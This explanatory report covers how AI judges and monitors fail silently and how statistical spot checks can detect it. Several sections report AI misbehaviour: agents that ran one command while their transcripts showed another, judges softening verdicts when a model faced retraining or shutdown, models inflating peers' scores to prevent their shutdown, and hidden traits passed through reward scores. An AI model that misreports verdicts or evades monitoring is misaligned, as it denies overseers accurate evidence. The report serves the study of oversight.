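# Detecting silent failures of AI judges before they cause harm

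## What AI judges do and when their failures are silent

An AI judge is an AI model that evaluates another model's output. People use its verdicts to score that model, train it, monitor it or decide whether to release it. A verdict can be pass or fail, a number on a scale, or a choice between two answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). They wanted an alternative to human grading of open-ended answers, which was slow and expensive, and a simple program could not grade such answers without an answer key. In their tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

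*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several current uses of AI judges' verdicts, including comparing models, providing the reward signals that train them, and selecting synthetic training data. Nobody reads all of these verdicts, because the judges are used to save people that work. A judge can therefore fail silently, giving one wrong verdict or a pattern of them without raising any alarm in the process that relies on it.

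### Four uses

The most visible use of AI judges is scoring benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines nine evaluations into one index, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Five of the nine, which carry 60% of the weight, depend at least partly on an AI judge. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna decides whether each answer matches the reference answer. For AA-Briefcase, which sets long office projects, the company uses panels of three judges from three developers to reduce favouritism towards any one model family. But each rubric item is graded by only one panel member, the same one for every model, so a blind spot on that item would affect every model's score. Some errors cancel out when a ranking averages over many verdicts. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli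 and Hardt (2026) found that model rankings built from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with accuracy rankings on tasks with known right answers.

Judges also supply training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A program can score code by running tests on it, but essays and advice need a judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using the model in training as its own judge for these harder cases. The model marks answers against rubrics, and the developers train its answering and judging together. According to the report, this gives robust scoring with few human annotations. However, a gap in the model's knowledge could spoil both the answer and the grade. This would be a shared blind spot, an error that several checks miss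 for the same reason. The choice of judge matters even without such overlap. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five different judges, and its final scores varied substantially.

Other judges read the logs of agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review sessions of its internal coding agents. The monitor examines the agents' actions and internal reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people.

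The newest use is reviewing safety research and the evidence behind it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Outside investigators led by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried to reconstruct what had happened from about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had to rely on what they called "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of the analysis. They knew that one classifier was poor at separating attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they could work around it by merging the two categories. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a later stage, in which AI agents would assemble the overall assessment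 of whether the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

### Counting a judge's errors

Counting a judge's errors requires ground truth, which is the correct verdict established independently of the judge. Suppose a judge has evaluated 100 outputs and experts have then determined which were bad.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
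|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 6 | 4 (misses) | 10 |
| Good output | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

A miss, or false negative, is a bad output that the judge passes. A false alarm, or false positive, is a good output that it flags. Prevalence is the share of outputs that are bad, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%.

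This judge agrees with the experts on 87 outputs out of 100, but a judge that passed everything without reading it would agree on 90. When bad outputs are rare, a judge can miss all of them and still have a high agreement rate, so the figure to ask for is sensitivity, the share of bad outputs the judge catches. Sensitivity can be low in practice. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites work by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in agent runs that had ended in a correct answer.

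Many judges give a suspicion score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the score that triggers a flag. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a typical method. The judges rated responses from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by manipulating the evaluation. The researchers then set the threshold so that 5% of good responses would be flagged. They did this separately for each judge and task environment because judges use different parts of the scale. A lower threshold would have caught more cheating but raised more false alarms.

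AUROC measures a judge across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a random bad output gets a higher suspicion score than a random good one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scoring each flag in the table as 1 and each pass as 0 gives a rough estimate. Ten bad and 90 good outputs make 900 pairs. The bad output scores higher in 6 × 81 = 486 pairs, and the two tie in 6 × 9 + 4 × 81 = 378. The AUROC is therefore (486 + 378 / 2) / 900 = 0.75.

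*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested AI judges on agents that announce success when they have failed. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, no combination of judge model and prompt scored an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even when the judge was given the full correct task specification. When false successes were compared with runs in which the agent admitted failing, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the judges rated the admitted failures as more suspicious. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer models may do better.

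Ground truth can be wrong too. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, reports several defects its makers found in their answer key. Some candidate answers had contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have lost marks on nearly half the preference items. The checks in place at the time had missed all of the defects.

### Mistaken or compromised, loud or silent

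A mistaken judge errs because it lacks ability or information, or is biased, not because it aims to mislead. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it also had a reference solution, it did so in 3. GPT-4 could solve at least one of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Missing information is easier to overlook. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, Artificial Analysis gives the judge the question, the answer and one marking criterion, but not the document itself, so the judge cannot catch an invented detail that the criterion does not mention.

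A compromised judge gives verdicts distorted by a goal of its own or by outside interference, such as an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the text under review. Checks that catch a mistaken judge may miss a compromised one, because a mistaken judge has no reason to behave differently under examination, while a compromised one might do well on the cases it recognises as tests. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one way a compromised judge could do damage, which is by passing hidden traits through its scores to the model it trains. The experiments compared students trained under paired judges, with sloth and lemur as one pair of traits, and tracked how far each student's preferences moved over 80 training steps. The effects varied between runs, and a liking for sloths is harmless, but someone reading the scores would have little reason to look for it.

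Failures of either sort can be obvious. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which the judge apparently marked 190 answers correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. That gave a very small model a perfect initial score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, which the researchers knew to be impossible. The error came from the program that read the judge's output, which searched for the word "correct" and found it inside "incorrect". If the bug had affected only one verdict in twenty, the totals would have looked ordinary.

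The silent kind often comes with reassuring numbers. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time and with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Anyone who tested it by running it twice would have come away satisfied. (The benchmark's scoring may itself contain errors, so the second figure is not a clean error rate.)

Training can widen such a gap. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on rubric rewards, then had other judges grade its answers against a set of physician criteria. The model's score fell by 8.2 points according to a judge from the same family as the training judge, and by 28.1 points according to an unrelated judge. The share of criteria that the related judge passed and the unrelated one failed rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after it, in three separate runs. Neither judge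 is ground truth, but the widening gap suggests that the model had learned to write answers that one family of judges favors. A developer who used only that family would have seen a much smaller decline.

### Five conditions for catching a failure in time

Catching a failure before it does harm takes five steps. The failure has to leave a trace, someone has to look there, that person has to recognise what they see, others have to believe them, and somebody has to act in time. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all five would succeed about 33% of the time.

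Traces can disappear by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a software setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones, leaving only the raw transcripts. Anthropic later had its Claude Sonnet 5 model reread every human turn from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Agents can also remove traces deliberately. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had worked out how to run one command while their transcript showed another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale.

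A trace does nothing until someone looks at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to outside systems in January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic discovered this only in August. For a judge, the equivalent delay is the detection lag, the time from its first wrong verdict to the moment someone recognises the failure. People can look in several ways:

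- A spot check compares a random sample of verdicts with ground truth.
- A planted error is a fault inserted on purpose, so that the correct verdict is known in advance.
- In a human audit, a person examines at length some work that a judge has passed or summarised.
- A sandwiching test has non-experts oversee a model with some form of help, and experts then score the result.

A wrong verdict is harder to recognize when it comes with plausible evidence. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked judges to check whether responses contained any word from a banned list. One judge cited banned words that were not in the response and flagged other words that were not on the list. The researchers noticed because a second judge disagreed and a person then read the disputed cases. In those cases, 16 of the first judge's 18 verdicts on content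 were defective. With one judge and no audit, the researchers would have seen only a confident verdict with a quotation as evidence.

Reviewers also have to believe a judge's flags. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and a judge flags every bad one along with 1% of the good ones. Among 100,000 outputs it raises 100 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten of every eleven flags an analyst opens are false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), from the educational software company MagicSchool, reports this problem in practice. Real failures had become rare, and false alarms threatened to overwhelm reviewers. The company made its 21 judges less sensitive and kept a pool of egregious failures to check that they still caught the worst cases. This is sensible for a classroom product, though it means missing some borderline cases.

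How much time there is to act on a judge's error depends on how the judge is used. A research team can regrade a benchmark in minutes if it has kept the answers. OpenAI's monitor, as Tarre describes it, reads sessions after they end, so even a correct flag comes after the agent has acted. A faulty reward has already changed the model by the time anyone questions it, and a wrong safety verdict may already have helped to get a model released.

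Researchers disagree about how often this chain will hold. Optimists expect ordinary testing and iteration to expose errors. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argued in a 2025 essay that much AI safety research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though he is less confident about the more conceptual work. Sceptics expect testing to miss the dangerous errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI agents to win human approval leaves behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice, and that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

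## Kinds of judge failure and the trace each leaves

Different checks expose different failures, so the person responsible for an AI judge first has to decide which of four kinds to look for. Scattered errors fall more or less at random across cases. A systematic blind spot is a type of fault that the judge repeatedly gets wrong. A context-dependent error comes from an output's surroundings, so the judge may assess the same answer correctly in one setting and wrongly in another. In deliberate misreporting, the judge gives a verdict that it has reason to think wrong, because the verdict serves some goal. The first three kinds can be simple mistakes. A single wrong verdict rarely shows which kind of failure it is, so the trace is usually a pattern across many verdicts.

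### Scattered errors

A language model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how this randomness affects verdicts. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the same question. But each judge was perfectly consistent on at least eight questions, and on eight others it went against its majority more than 20% of the time. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality as a stress test and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the inconsistency may come from a preference for the first position.

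Setting a judge's temperature to zero does not remove the scatter in its verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. On average, two runs gave different verdicts on the same prompt 6.4% of the time, but the same one of the two models won overall in all ten runs. Scattered errors therefore do the most damage when a single verdict decides something, such as whether a monitor sends an agent's session to a human reviewer.

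Scattered errors are the easiest failure to find and to reduce. Rerunning the judge reveals them, and a majority vote over several runs removes many of them. Yagubyan estimated that a vote needs 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But voting helps only on cases where the judge is right more often than not. The majority of 11 independent runs will be right about 92% of the time on a case where a single run is right 70% of the time, but only about 8% of the time on a case where a single run is right 30% of the time.

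Rerunning a judge doesn't expose mistakes that it repeats every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were almost perfectly consistent when rerun but had a strong position bias, favoring an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt. Qwen 3 8B chose the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Swapping the two answers quickly exposes this bias.

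### Systematic blind spots

Missing information is one source of blind spots. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. The answer was fluent and declined to guess, as a careful assistant should when it lacks information. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer and cited the price range.

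The three researchers, who work at Hosho, then repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying for a better judge did not close this gap, even though Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

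A judge that lacks the evidence can also flag good work as bad. On news summaries, a judge that had not seen the article flagged 93% of the sentences containing errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. When it had the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones. The trace of this failure is many complaints that prove groundless when someone checks them against the source.

Acting on those complaints can make answers worse. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues used requests with constraints that a program could check, such as length or required keywords. The models' first answers met 84% of the constraints. This fell to 70% after the models revised on the advice of a judge that had seen only the answers, but rose to 87% when the prompt simply told them to revise. Most deployed judges see more than this one did, but the pass rate still fell by 8 points in a smaller follow-up where the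 judge saw the user's request without the constraints, as if a developer had put those in separate instructions. On arithmetic problems, however, telling the model to revise without feedback did more damage than giving it advice from a judge that saw only the answers.

Adding material that looks helpful can make a judge less precise. Many pipelines already hold a reference answer, and giving it to the judge helped on questions with one right answer. For news summaries, however, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the improvement in precision (the share of flags that are right) that the article had brought, probably because the judge began to flag faithful sentences that the reference didn't mention. These results come from a few datasets and judges. Only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers wrote down in advance and tested met the criteria set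 for them, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory behind them.

Some judges do not use relevant information they are given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 safety judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing assumptions.

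An output's style can also hide a fault. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. Another model then rewrote the responses as bullet points, news reports and stories while keeping their meaning. Human labels for the stories matched the original labels. The miss rate of the judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose by 0.24.

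| Safety judge | Miss rate, original responses | Miss rate, rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The test included only 50 harmful responses, so the HarmBench judge's increase amounts to 12 extra misses, and these judges are now old. Still, the failure would have been easy to overlook because the judge also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, so its overall accuracy fell only from 0.83 to 0.75 while its misses tripled. Comparing its verdicts on the same content in two styles would have revealed the problem, as would tracking misses separately from accuracy.

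### Errors that depend on context

In a context-dependent error, the output stays the same but something around it changes the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when a model's future depends on the result. Three judges marked the same 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe under four system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before its task). One prompt was neutral. The other three each added one consequence, which was that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal from service, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

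The effect was clearest on subtly harmful answers to HarmBench requests. The table gives the percentage of these answers that each judge flagged as unsafe.

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Decommissioning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

The typical effect is smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety benchmarks, depending on the judge and the prompt. The detailed results in their appendix give lower averages, roughly 0.3 to 2.6 points, because the judges shifted less on the second benchmark and sometimes became stricter. The largest single drop, 9.8 points, came from a judge run at a temperature of 0.6, so part of it may be random variation.

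There are two main explanations for the leniency. One is conflict avoidance. Training rewards models for being agreeable, so a judge may avoid harsh verdicts when the prompt suggests that a lot depends on them. The other is strategic leniency, in which the judge considers what will happen to the other model and softens its verdict for that model's benefit. Gupta and colleagues lean towards conflict avoidance, partly because the judges were also lenient under the deployment prompt, where the researchers had expected strictness. That argument seems weak, since a judge favoring the other model would also be lenient when high scores led to deployment. The comparison between the two threats is better evidence against strategic leniency, because a protective judge should react more strongly to permanent removal than to retraining, and on average these judges reacted less.

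Neither explanation fits all the results. On a set of ordinary questions, all three judges became stricter about answers that needlessly refused to help. It is also possible that any extra sentence about a safety audit would change the verdicts, and the experiment didn't test a neutral sentence of similar length to rule this out.

Gupta and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning for words connected with the consequences. They found none in 4,560 verdicts and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning cannot expose this bias. That result is doubtful because the search list included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should occasionally appear when a judge discusses harmful requests. The search may have failed. Running the judge with and without the added sentence exposes the shift whether or not the search worked.

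Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, ran a better-controlled test with newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, that could run code and query databases to check an agent's work. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and judged it a failure or a success. They ran each case three times with the note and three times without it, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. On four of the five datasets, it was more effective at making judges fail good work than pass bad work, so context does not always push judges towards leniency.

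Here the judges' written reasoning often revealed the error. In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion in writing and then gave the opposite verdict. A one-line warning against deferring to earlier reviews cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced how often the note corrected a mistake, from 30% to 12%.

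Judges can also be lenient towards work they have just produced, which matters because coding agents often review their own code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models. In the self-review condition, a model wrote a code patch and then rated it, either in the same response or in its next turn. In the comparison condition, the model rated the same patch in a new conversation, where the patch appeared in a user message. The software's own tests established which patches worked.

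GPT-5's ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Same-response review misranked about 11% of pairs of working and failing patches, up from about 1%. Self-review mostly raised the ratings of failing patches. In one security test, it made a judge five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented a malicious instruction hidden in the code. The bias appeared when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own output, and merely telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference.

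A developer would normally test such a judge on a fixed validation set, a collection of outputs prepared in advance with known verdicts. This understates the bias because other models or people wrote those outputs, so the judge never rates something it has just produced. Pasting an old patch into the conversation as if the judge had written it does not fully recreate the situation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the self-review formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer relying on that figure could choose a threshold that lets through far more bad patches than intended. To measure the bias, the developer has to let the judge produce new work and rate it in the format it will use in deployment. Moving the work into a new conversation avoids most of the problem but uses some extra compute.

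### Deliberate misreporting

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown, including by inflating their scores. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Models in the replication protected a human colleague facing dismissal about as much, so the behavior does not seem to be a special loyalty to other AI systems. It could reflect a general reluctance to cause harm, but the replication did not test causes.

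Deliberate misreporting has no fixed trace, because a judge with a goal can choose where to misreport. Rare false verdicts would look like scattered errors, and false verdicts on one subject would look like a blind spot. Errors that consistently favor a particular outcome would be more suspicious, as would better performance on cases that the judge can recognize as tests. The judge's written reasoning may also reveal misreporting. In the replication, nearly all the transcripts in which the model Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions showed that it had noticed the conflict and offered a justification, but other models may not reveal as much in their reasoning.

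An innocent bias can also look like collusion. Khullar and colleagues point out that a judge that favors its own work produces much the same results as one that deliberately covers for a copy of itself, although the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming. Self-serving verdicts therefore don't prove intent, and a developer who has ruled out scheming still has to test for them.

The table below lists the available checks for each kind of failure. No check is certain to work, and a second judge may miss the same errors as the first.

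| Kind of failure | Checks that could show it | Checks that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | Rerunning the judge on the same cases; spot checks, which also estimate how often the verdicts are wrong | Comparing overall rankings, which may stay the same; a single run on a handful of test cases |
| Systematic blind spots | Spot checks by someone who has the missing evidence; planted errors of the relevant type; the same content in another style or order | Rerunning the judge; a majority vote; a more capable judge with the same inputs; a human audit that relies on the judge's summary |
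| Context-dependent errors | Paired runs that change only the context; spot checks on verdicts from real use; tests on the judge's own fresh output | A fixed validation set in a neutral setting; reading the judge's reasoning, which may not mention the cause |
| Deliberate misreporting | Spot checks that the judge cannot predict; planted errors that look like ordinary work; downstream results that contradict the verdicts | Tests that the judge can recognize; asking the judge to explain itself; review by a copy of the same model |

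## Spot checks against ground truth

A spot check samples verdicts at random, so it can catch errors that nobody thought to test for, but it finds rare errors slowly. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate reviews them all.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
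| Good output | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only about one passed output in 940 is bad, and the spot check has to find some of these 10 misses.

### Choosing which outputs to check

Reading only the flagged outputs cannot reveal the judge's misses, because every miss is among the outputs that the judge passed. Someone usually reads the flagged outputs anyway, because flags call for action, but reading all 585 would show only that 90 of them, or 15%, were justified.

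Reviewing only flagged outputs can also mislead. If the judge's sensitivity fell to 50%, reviewers would find 50 justified flags and 495 false ones. If the judge had instead stayed the same and the model had improved so that only 56 outputs were bad, they would find 50 and 497. Reviewers could not use the flags alone to distinguish these cases, although the weakened judge misses 50 bad outputs and the healthy one misses 6.

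Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) make this a formal requirement in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They use an AI judge to reduce human labelling, and their guarantee holds only if every true failure has some chance of being checked against ground truth. Otherwise, the judge could keep missing one kind of failure and nobody would count it.

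The sample therefore has to include outputs that the judge passed, and these should come from real use. If the team draws the sample at random after the judge has given its verdicts, a compromised judge cannot adjust its verdicts based on which ones people will check. The reviewer also needs any evidence that the judge lacked, or both may pass the same bad answer.

### How many outputs to check

Let p be the share of passed outputs that are misses. A random sample of n passed outputs contains no misses with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 10/9,415 and n = 500, this is 41%. The formula allows the same output to be drawn twice, and sampling without repeats raises the chance to 42%. A team that checks 500 outputs by hand is therefore more likely than not to find no misses.

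The same formula gives an upper limit on p when all n checks are clean. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would occur 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 clean checks, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%, which would be 56 misses among the 9,415 passed outputs. A judge that caught 90 bad outputs and missed 56 would have a sensitivity of 62%, so 500 clean checks do not rule out a judge that misses more than a third of bad outputs.

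Solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

| Misses among passed outputs | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If misses are a tenth as common, about ten times as many checks are needed. The table assumes a very large supply of outputs, but the example has only 9,415, and a sample without repeats needs about 2,440 of them, roughly a quarter.

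Finding one miss proves that misses exist but gives only a crude estimate of how many. Each miss found in a sample of 500 represents about 19 in the whole set. If reviewers have also confirmed the 90 justified flags, the estimated sensitivity drops from 100% with no misses found to 83% with one and 70% with two, with no possible values in between.

Repeated checks can still detect a large drop in the judge's sensitivity. When the judge is working normally, a sample of 500 would contain three or more misses only about 1.4% of the time. If sensitivity fell to 50%, a sample would contain that many about half the time. A team that investigated whenever it found three or more misses would therefore notice the drop after about two rounds of checks, on average.

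The sample can be weighted toward some items. For over a year, Pinterest has used an AI model to label a weighted random sample and measure how much policy-breaking content its users see each day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample in which popular and suspicious-looking items are more likely to be selected, but every item has some chance. The analysts then divide each result by its selection probability to correct for the weighting. In three policy areas, the share of violations was 6 to 11 times as high in samples that used suspicion scores as in samples weighted by views alone.

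The same approach works on a judge's passed outputs. Suppose the most suspicious tenth of the 9,415 contains 6 of the 10 misses. If a team checks 250 outputs from that group and 250 from the rest, its chance of finding at least one miss rises from 42% to 86%. Each miss found in the suspicious group then counts as about 4 in the estimate, and each miss found in the rest counts as about 34. But the gain depends on how well the suspicion scores predict the judge's own mistakes. If all 10 misses were in the rest, as they might be if the judge had a systematic blind spot, the chance would fall to 26%. Using suspicion scores from a different model may help, unless that model has the same blind spot.

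### Estimating the true rate of bad outputs

Judges' flag rates often appear on dashboards as if they were failure rates. In the example the flag rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true prevalence of 1%. If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the figure. The flag rate combines justified flags with false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

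Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct.

Suppose the judge's sensitivity falls to 50%, perhaps because the model starts making a new kind of mistake. The judge flags 50 bad outputs and 495 good ones, so the flag rate drops to 5.45%. The team still believes that sensitivity is 90%, so its corrected estimate becomes (0.0545 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.53%. The dashboard shows the failure rate almost halving, but the model produces as many bad outputs as before, and the judge misses five times as many of them.

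Changes in the false-alarm rate distort the estimate even more. If it rose from 5% to 6%, the corrected prevalence would jump to 2.2%. If it fell to 4%, the estimate would be negative. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare violations. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false.

Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and keeps re-estimating the judge's rates of false alarms and missed violations. Because labelling errors usually push estimates of rare violations upwards, Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect until experts have examined the items that contributed most. This is sensible for false alarms, but when the judge starts missing more violations, the estimate falls. Sudden falls should therefore be treated with the same suspicion, and experts should examine the items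 that the judge passed.

### Correcting a judge with few human labels

Re-estimating sensitivity is expensive because it requires bad outputs, which are rare. A random sample of 500 outputs from the example would contain about five. If the judge caught all five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from 48% to 100%. A judge whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would catch at least four of five nearly one time in five. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within ten percentage points takes about 35 bad outputs, and so about 3,500 random labels. (The labels may themselves contain errors.)

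*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortage. With few human labels, a standard estimate can produce implausible error rates for the judge. The paper's method restricts both error rates to ranges calculated from the labelled data, then estimates them together with the model's failure rate. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. These improvements are useful, but smaller than the gain from having thirty-five bad outputs instead of five.

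Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average verdict without separately estimating its error rates. A team averages the judge's verdicts over all outputs, then adjusts that average by the mean difference between human and judge verdicts on a small labelled sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, provides software for this, which does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a spurious finding was often greatest when agreement was "almost perfect".

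When failures are rare, the judge may add very little to the human labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between human and judge verdicts should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. In the running example it is only about 0.13, because the judge raises 495 false alarms alongside its 90 correct flags, even though its sensitivity is 90%. Such a judge can still be useful for finding bad outputs, since 15% of the outputs it flags are bad, compared with 1% of all outputs. It is much less useful for estimating how many bad outputs there are.

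The same problem affects release decisions, where a developer may want to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a statistical test for this. It works as follows:

1. People label a small set of outputs, and the developer uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.
2. The developer converts the limit on true failures into a limit on flags. With a limit of 2%, the example judge should flag less than 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 6.7% of outputs.
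3. The developer lowers that limit to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Fewer human labels mean a larger reduction.
4. The model passes if the judge's flag rate on a large set of outputs is below the reduced limit.

The test keeps the risk of certifying an unsafe model near a chosen level, such as 5%. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same source, so the test is invalid if the judge becomes less accurate after calibration. Feng and colleagues also note that the test's approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

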